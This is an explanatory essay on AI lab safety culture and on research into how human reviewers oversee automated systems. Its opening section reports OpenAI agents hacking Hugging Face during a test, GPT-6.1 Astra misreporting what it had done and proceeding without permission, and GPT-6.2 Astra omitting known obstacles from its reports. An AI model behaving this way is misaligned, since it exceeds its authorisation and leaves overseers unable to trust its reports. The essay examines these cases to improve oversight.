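David Robinson made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of the company's most advanced models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* summarises his essay in The Atlantic, which criticises OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment". Robinson describes this as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge.

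Robinson thinks this worked well for chatbots, but in WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he argues that AI agents, which take actions in the world, need much more redundancy. In aviation, he says, a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster, because other safeguards exist. In the essay, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson writes that, as far as he knows, he never had a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe.

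The GPT-4o update offers some support for both Robinson and his critics. Within days, real use exposed a fault that every pre-launch check had missed, and OpenAI could undo the change. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment on similar grounds, saying that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replied that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise. He objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up releases but teaches little.

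Undoing a change also helps less once an agent has done damage. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, many of the known incidents of this kind involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. Stricter launch decisions would not have prevented those incidents.

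In response to Robinson, OpenAI said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The company added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, responded more sympathetically than the company did, calling the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

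Robinson led the writing of the safety reports, so he was well placed to see how launches worked. But his main complaint is that the company moves too fast and has too few layers of protection. Those problems make a bad launch more likely whether or not anyone trusts a score over a tester's judgment.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, confirms that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, so the decision probably had a commercial cost.

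GPT-6.1 Astra had also done badly on OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, so this case is less clearly the opposite of what happened in 2025 than it first appears. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

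The test results therefore matched the researchers' judgement. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but it doesn't show whether the company would keep its 2025 promise, which was about models that do well on the tests but still worry the people who try them. Outsiders might not hear about such a case even if OpenAI kept its word, since a company has little reason to announce that it dropped a minor update because a few testers disliked it.

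OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra, despite measuring and disclosing a related weakness. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. This fault may have been milder than the dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra, but the published summary does not compare the two models.

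## Is expert judgement more reliable than a measurement?

Expert judgement is usually not more reliable than a measurement when the same question comes up repeatedly and somebody has recorded how earlier cases turned out. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas on such questions since the 1950s, and the experts have seldom done better. The engineers who worried about Challenger's O-rings faced a different kind of question, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold.

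### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included reoffending, violence and success in education. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

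In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of clinicians' judgement with a formula's predictions, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. The formulas' advantage was largest on tasks as varied as diagnosing throat infections and predicting who would leave a job. Even when the two do equally well, the formula is the better choice in practice because it costs very little to apply once built.

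The formulas were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein point out that this research found no case of clinicians missing a strong signal that a formula used. People generally learn to find strong signals if they get enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas get their advantage from weak signals, which people struggle to detect and don't apply consistently.

In all these studies, both sides answered a question the researchers had chosen, about an outcome the researchers could check. A clinician who noticed that a patient had some other problem got no credit. The results are therefore strong evidence about weighing known factors, but they provide little evidence about noticing unexpected ones.

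### Experts who disagree with themselves

In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician by estimating how much weight that person gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Because the formulas were built without the correct diagnoses, their advantage could only have come from applying each clinician's own rule more consistently.

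Suppose a judgement consists of the clinician's rule plus random variation, and accuracy means correlation with the truth. Then

accuracy of clinician = accuracy of rule × √(variance of rule ÷ (variance of rule + variance of random part)).

If a clinician's rule has a correlation of 0.50 with the truth, and random variation makes up 36 per cent of the total variance in the clinician's judgements, those judgements have a correlation of 0.40 with the truth. A meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) confirmed that consistency explains much of the advantage of formulas over people.

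Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test profiles, so they had no information that the formula lacked. When a doctor in a clinic departs from the usual rule, the departure may be noise or a response to something unusual about the patient.

Experts also shift their standards with the setting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 old mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, first without an AI program and then, at least six weeks later, with one. Half of the mammograms came from women who turned out to have cancer within two years.

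| Who read the mammograms | Cancers detected, out of 379 | Healthy women flagged, out of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 232 | 6 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 | 124 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 284 | 53 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers but flagged about 20 times as many healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists, who hadn't been told how many cancers to expect, gradually realised there were many and became quicker to suspect cancer. The radiologists were also different people from the original readers and lacked the women's earlier images, so the study setting may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is large for the same images, and a program with a fixed threshold would have given the same results both times.

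Code reviewers are inconsistent too, as METR found when maintainers approved only 68 per cent of changes that their own projects had already accepted.

### Algorithm aversion

People may reject a formula even after seeing it outperform a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on a formula's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the formula perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence more quickly in a formula than in a person who made the same mistake.

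Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person is right in 70. Someone who switches from the formula to the person's judgement after the formula's first visible mistake will get ten fewer correct answers in every 100 cases.

Rejecting correct advice from a machine is the opposite error to automation bias. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this under-reliance, and call accepting wrong advice over-reliance. One person could easily make both errors. People may trust a machine too much until they see it make a mistake, and too little afterwards. The students in Skitka's experiments mostly missed their aid's mistakes, whereas Dietvorst's participants saw how the forecasts turned out.

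*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis with more than 76,000 participants, found that consumers' aversion to AI was small on average, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but depended heavily on context and was changing fast. Professionals might behave differently, but there is less evidence about them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

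In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect formula if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing these changes may be worthwhile if it gets a good formula into use, even though they can make its forecasts worse.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides the best test so far of handing part of an expert's work to a program. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI program first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

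*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

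| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44 per cent less reading, and screening found 29 per cent more cancers with hardly any more false alarms. Interval cancers matter most, because they show what screening missed. These fell by 12 per cent with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it did, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

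Gommers and colleagues also report a detection rate of 80.5 per cent in the AI group, compared with 73.8 per cent in the control group. The comparison is not straightforward, because each rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers known after two years, which was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The women were assigned to the groups at random, so the control group probably had a similar number of cancers, some still undetected. The next screening may have caught some of the AI group's extra cancers in time, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation for most of the gain.

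The total could also hide a drop in detection of one type of cancer. Screening with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 40 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but these cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram.

MASAI suggests that reviewers can see a score without becoming careless. The radiologists could see the program's risk score from the start, although they were supposed to reveal its marks on the image only at the end of their reading. The designers wanted the score to influence them, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and search harder on high-risk ones. But at least one radiologist read every woman's images, and the radiologists did not simply follow the program. It put 1.2 per cent of examinations in its highest risk category, for which the radiologists were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious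 false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women.

The trial supports replacing the second reader with the AI for most women, but it did not test the AI alone. Many Swedish regions have started to use the method, according to Lund University.

### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and a program together did better than the person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

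Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI.

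The hotel result shows how oversight can reduce accuracy. If people overruled the AI on 20 of every 100 reviews, correcting 8 mistakes and introducing 12, the score would fall from 73 to 69.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, reports no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss has reappeared with generative AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

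The shortfall comes from a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and their results are in the same direction. A firm that adds a reviewer to a program that already outperforms the reviewer should measure whether errors increase.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. Practice may also help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should test how people learn to work with AI, because people need to learn in order to adapt how they use it.

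### When does intuition deserve trust?

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had spent much of his studying how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper, but they ended up with a shared test. An expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues to what is happening or what will happen next.
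- The expert has had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition because share prices already reflect any public information that could predict them.

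Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

An expert's confidence in a judgement can't replace checking it against results. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about them.

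An expert can also be reliable on one task and unreliable on another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud.

### A radiologist, a safety engineer and an AI tester

A radiologist who reads mammograms works with fairly regular cues and gets plenty of practice, but gets better feedback on suspected cancers than on all-clears. At the rates in MASAI's control group, 5,000 examinations include about 25 cancers that screening finds, 72 false alarms and 9 cancers that appear later. Further tests soon show which of the suspected cases are cancer. The 9 missed cancers may take up to two years to appear, and the radiologist learns from them only if somebody reports back. We therefore have more reason to trust a radiologist's suspicion than an all-clear. Deciding whether a new AI program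 is safe for a whole hospital is a different task, which the same radiologist may never have done.

Safety engineers get better feedback on parts than on disasters. A seal on a test rig either holds or leaks, and the engineer finds out the same day. But if a plant has a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year, an engineer who works there for 30 years has a 74 per cent chance of never seeing one. During those years, neglecting a valve and maintaining it properly will usually have the same visible result. So an engineer's feeling that a plant is safe is weak evidence, even after a long career. Boisjoly's worry about the O-rings had a better basis because he had inspected the seals that came back from the coldest flight. Engineers can also give reasons that other people can check without relying on intuition.

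An AI tester is in the weakest position of the three. Developers replace their models every few months, so a habit that signalled trouble in one model may mean nothing in the next. Testers get feedback on faults that show up quickly, such as the flattery that appeared within days of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. They get very little on rare faults or on models the company holds back because of their doubts. By this test, an experienced tester's sense that a model's tone has changed deserves some weight, but a general impression that the model is safe deserves almost none. A company could cheaply give testers more feedback by having them write down their concerns before every launch and later comparing those concerns with what went wrong.

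### Cases of a new kind

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception to the formula. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will very likely go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the forecast, which doesn't account for broken legs.

This suggests dividing the work. A formula should weigh known factors in repeated cases, provided that the outcome is measurable and conditions stay the same. A person must then notice the kinds of cases and failures that the formula was not built for. Kahneman and Klein partly accept this division, since they want people to supervise algorithms and watch for relevant changes. But they also cite Skitka's research, which shows how passive such supervisors can become.

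Experts who may overrule a formula will sometimes see broken legs that aren't there. Suppose the formula is always wrong about new kinds of case. Letting the expert overrule it then improves accuracy only if

*n* × *h* > (1 − *n*) × *a* × *d*,

where *n* is the share of cases that are new, *h* is the share of these that the expert spots and gets right, *a* is the share of ordinary cases that the expert mistakes for new ones, and *d* is how much less accurate the expert is than the formula on those.

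Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are new. The expert gets 7 of the 10 right but also overrules the formula on 5 per cent of the ordinary cases, where the expert is right 70 per cent of the time and the formula 90 per cent. This gains 7 correct answers on the new cases and loses about 10 on the ordinary ones. If the expert overrules only 2 per cent of the ordinary cases, the loss falls to 4 and there is a net gain. Letting the expert overrule the formula is also worthwhile if mistakes on new cases are far more serious than other mistakes, as they can be in a refinery. An expert who only asks for a closer look, without replacing the formula's answer, adds time but does not reduce accuracy.

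Klein regards recognising that a situation is abnormal as a mark of expertise. This is plausible, because although nobody can practise on a failure that has never happened, a person who knows well what normal looks like can notice a departure from it. The evidence is mostly descriptive, though. The nurses were recognising infections, which are common, so their case shows that experts can notice what a test misses, but not that they can spot something new.

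In many accidents, experienced people noticed an odd reading and explained it away, as happened at Three Mile Island, at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon. But inquiries study disasters, so their reports contain fewer cases in which an operator recognised a new problem and dealt with it.

*Confirmation bias* describes a direct test by Liu and colleagues (2021), who gave human-AI teams examples unlike those the AI had learned from, on three difficult tasks. The teams still did no better than the AI alone. This does not settle the matter, because unfamiliar examples of a known task are not the same as a new kind of failure, but it is a reason not to assume that people take over well when cases fall outside a program's training.

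The main reason to give experts the second task is therefore that a formula with fixed inputs cannot do it; their record of success is a weaker reason. Some programs do not have this limit. AI agents that audit other models, for example, can search for misbehaviour without a fixed list of questions, but it is unclear whether they would miss fewer new kinds of failure than human experts do.

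## Which ways of organising a review keep reviewers alert?

A reviewer looking for unfamiliar failures has to stay attentive through long runs of cases with nothing wrong. Skitka's experiments showed that instructions alone do little. Changing how the review works has done better in some experiments, but the results are mixed overall. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The measures researchers tried helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

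### Judging before seeing the answer

A radiologist who has to record a finding before seeing the program's mark can't simply agree with it, and so has to examine the image. If the two then disagree, the image needs a second look. The hospital can also count how often its radiologists abandon a correct finding after seeing the program's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two similar ones on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute for it, to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often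 people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion behind a hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The hurdles more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. All three hurdles worked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than a short wait.

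Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. On those figures, a hurdle gains 19 correct answers for every 100 cases in which the AI is wrong and loses 5 for every 100 in which it is right, so it raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would gain about one correct answer in every 100 cases and lose nearly five. The five-point fall could be chance, but it is a reason to reserve hurdles for decisions where following wrong advice is a more serious mistake than rejecting correct advice. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using them only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

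Participants also rated the hurdles as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses review software by asking reviewers what they prefer may pick the wrong one. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got the whole answer right rose from 2 to 11 per cent, compared with a rise from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, which could be due to chance.

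Some separate evidence suggests that the order matters. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites similar findings about older programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. When a poor program's marks were visible from the start, radiologists' performance fell significantly. In another study, immediate marks shortened the reading time, but the radiologists detected fewer cancers. Hospitals usually buy these programs partly to save reading time, and they lose much of that saving if radiologists have to read every image before seeing the marks.

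### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to AI advice, hoping people will notice when the reasoning is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as unaided people on each task, so nobody could get the best result just by following it. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the phrases in a review that had most influenced the answer.

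Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89 per cent with the confidence figure alone and 88 per cent with an explanation as well. Explanations did not significantly improve the results on any task, even when people had written them. On the book reviews, however, an explanation improved performance by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. People easily recognised most of the AI's mistakes on that task. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have become wary of the AI because they learned after each answer whether they had been right.

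Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that most explanations fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They asked 340 people to find the true exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting made no difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a route crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. In terms of the clerk's calculation about payment forms, the explanation reduced *k*, the effort of a check.

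A maze route is an unusually good explanation because it contains everything a reviewer needs to refute a wrong answer. A heat map on a mammogram shows which area a program flagged, but the radiologist still has to decide whether that area is suspicious. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists 15 mammogram examinations with a suggested grade for each breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists also saw a heat map, and others saw a heat map and a list of features such as density and shape. The radiologists tended to follow the wrong suggestions with or without these explanations. Videos about the limits of medical AI also had little effect.

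The radiologists had to click a button to see each suggestion, as in one of Buçinca's designs, but the suggestions still influenced them strongly. The button may have reduced this influence somewhat, since there was no group that saw the suggestions automatically to compare them with.

A hospital comparing two programs could plant wrong answers and time how long radiologists take to refute them using each program's explanations. The hospital would learn more from this than from asking radiologists whether the explanations seem helpful.

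### A traffic light from other models

Software can show how likely an answer is to be wrong instead of explaining it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial from 2026 in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

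In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, planted errors lowered doctors' scores by 14 points. If the two trials are comparable, a gain of 7.6 points would make up about half of that loss. The doctors in the 2026 trial received both kinds of information together, so the result cannot show which one helped.

The rating for each case was the average from three other language models, each from a different family. Models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes, and the light would then be green when it should be red. The trial probably understates this problem because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and the other models may be less likely to share those errors than ones ChatGPT made on its own.

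Suppose, as an invented example, that the light is red for 80 of 100 wrong recommendations and green for the 20 that the other models also get wrong. If doctors catch 40 per cent of errors without a light, 80 per cent with a red light and 20 per cent with a green one, the light raises the number they catch from 40 to 68. But among the 20 shared errors, the number falls from 8 to 4. On these figures the light is worth having, but the hospital would need another check for the errors the models share.

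### Practice with the system's failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared warning people about a system's failures with letting them experience some. In their experiment, 24 engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. During training, the experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail. For half the students, it worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it failed to announce two of the ten faults, and the experimenters made sure these students found out.

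Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and failed to announce the tenth. Among the students who had only heard a warning, 80 per cent missed this fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had apparently learned from one failure what the others had learned in training. The training is still valuable where missing the first unannounced fault could cause an explosion.

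The aid announced the last fault but diagnosed it wrongly. About 74 per cent of the students followed the diagnosis, and training with missed alarms made no difference. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong, which fits the view that people can look at contrary evidence without paying enough attention to it. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students were trained with wrong diagnoses instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

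Training therefore seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure they practised. A hospital whose program can both overlook tumours and mark healthy tissue would have to cover both mistakes in its training, and no course can cover a kind of failure nobody knows about. The experiment was small, and because the students were tested on the day they were trained, it does not show whether they would have been as watchful six months later.

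### Accountability for being right

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result for 52 students identifying friends and enemies in simulated combat. Students whose automated aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but there was no such difference among students held accountable for their performance.

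The results for professional pilots are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied accountability in the simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down a healthy engine. It did not significantly change their performance, perhaps because airline pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found the same pattern among students. But conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, so this pattern doesn't show that employers can increase checking by imposing accountability.

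Paying people for correct answers works similarly. In another maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the 114 participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct one earned more money. The clerk's calculation predicts this, since the payment raises *L*, the reviewer's own loss from an error.

The effect of accountability also depends on which mistakes have consequences. Fear of legal consequences gave two radiologists in Kim's study a reason to defer to the program even when they doubted it. A reviewer with a daily quota is accountable for speed, and so has a reason to check less.

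An employer can reward accuracy only if it finds out which decisions were right. That can take up to two years in breast screening, and it may never happen for the safety reviewers at a refinery.

### Doing some of the work by hand

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as established that people become less complacent if they take back control from time to time. Its computer model of human performance reproduces this effect and others, such as the influence of variable reliability, but fitting laboratory results does not show how large the benefit would be at work. Practice by hand might also prevent deskilling, which is why van de Sande and colleagues recommended regular colonoscopies without AI.

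Working by hand has a cost if the machine is better at the task. Take a program that catches 95 per cent of faults, a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of those it misses, and the same reviewer catching 85 per cent when working alone. Together they catch 96.5 per cent. If the reviewer does one case in ten without the program, the overall rate is

0.9 × (95 + 5*r*) + 0.1 × 85 = 94 + 4.5*r*,

where *r* is the share of the program's misses that the reviewer now catches in the other nine cases. To get back to 96.5 per cent, *r* would have to rise from 30 to about 56 per cent. If the reviewer does only one case in fifty by hand, *r* has to rise to about 35 per cent, which is more plausible.

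An organisation can avoid most of this loss by running the program on the manual cases afterwards. The reviewer still gets practice, and the program can still catch what the reviewer missed. This is the same as having the reviewer judge before seeing the program's answer, but only on a sample of cases, so it takes much less time.

### Caseload limits

Limiting caseloads could help keep reviewers alert, because people check automation less when other work competes for their attention, as they did in the 1993 experiment. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that simple practice does not overcome this. The research does not show how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day, and results from a half-hour session are weak evidence about a year of full-time work.

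An organisation can calculate whether its reviewers have enough time. If an AI program produces 1,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all would take 24 people working seven hours each. Two reviewers would have about 50 seconds for each decision. They could instead check 84 randomly chosen decisions properly. The other 916 would then have no human check, which may be unacceptable if any one of them could be disastrous. But the organisation would get a usable estimate of the program's error rate from the sample, and it might learn almost nothing from 1,000 hurried approvals.

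*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. It warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Two reviewers with 50 seconds per decision are in that position, as is a tester who has enough time but no power to block a launch.

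A caseload limit also does not guarantee that people will use the time to check. The clerk whose program is 99.9 per cent reliable has little reason to review a form, even on a quiet day.

### Seeded errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert a false image of a gun or a bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, which is called threat image projection. The machine shows the screener that it was a test if they raise the alarm, and reports the miss if they let the bag through. Most screeners will never see a real bomb, so without false images they would get almost no practice at finding bombs and no feedback on whether they could.

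The false images are seeded errors, known faults that an organisation places among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. A payment office could do the same. A clerk who reviews 100 forms a day from a program that is 99.9 per cent reliable meets a real error about once every ten working days. If the manager adds two wrong forms a day, the clerk has a reason to keep looking and soon finds out about any misses. The manager can also see how well the clerk is checking without waiting for customers to complain.

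Bahner's experiment offers some support for the idea that seeding errors keeps people alert, since experiencing missed alarms made the students more watchful. But those failures came during training, and the effect did not extend to wrong diagnoses. Seeding errors in ordinary work also makes reviewers spend time on artificial faults, and somebody has to remove every one before it does damage. Reviewers may also raise more false alarms if they come to think faults are common, as the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study apparently did.

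The measurement itself is straightforward. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 35 ÷ 50, or 70 per cent. A sample of 50 leaves a good deal of uncertainty, which Wilson's formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval expresses as

(*d* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *d* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96. With *d* at 0.7 and *n* at 50, this is (0.738 ± 0.133) ÷ 1.077, or about 56 to 81 per cent. Catching 140 of 200 would narrow the interval to 63–76 per cent.

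The interval matters when managers compare reviewers. A colleague who catches 40 of 50 errors has an estimated rate of 80 per cent, with an interval of 67 to 89 per cent. The two intervals overlap widely, and a difference of five errors could easily be luck, so ranking the two reviewers on it would be unfair.

Managers can also use the rate to estimate how many real faults were missed. If the reviewer found 14 real faults last year and catches 70 per cent, there were probably about 20 in total, and the reviewer missed about 6 of them. At the ends of the interval, the number missed would be about 3 or 11. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as the seeded ones.

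That assumption is the weak point, because people can only seed faults they have thought of. A screener might reliably spot the guns in the machine's image library and still miss a weapon made from parts that look harmless. Catching more seeded guns would make the estimate of the screener's score more precise, but it wouldn't show whether they would spot the other weapon.

The detection rate for seeded errors can mislead an organisation, as any other metric can. Suppose that 80 per cent of real faults are of the kinds the organisation seeds. A reviewer catches 70 per cent of those kinds and 50 per cent of the rest, which is 66 per cent overall. The organisation then starts paying a bonus for catching seeded errors, so the reviewer concentrates on them and catches 90 per cent of the seeded kinds but only 20 per cent of the others. Overall detection rises to 76 per cent, and the dashboard shows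 90. But the reviewer now misses 80 per cent of the unfamiliar faults, up from 50, and noticing those faults was the main reason for having a person there.

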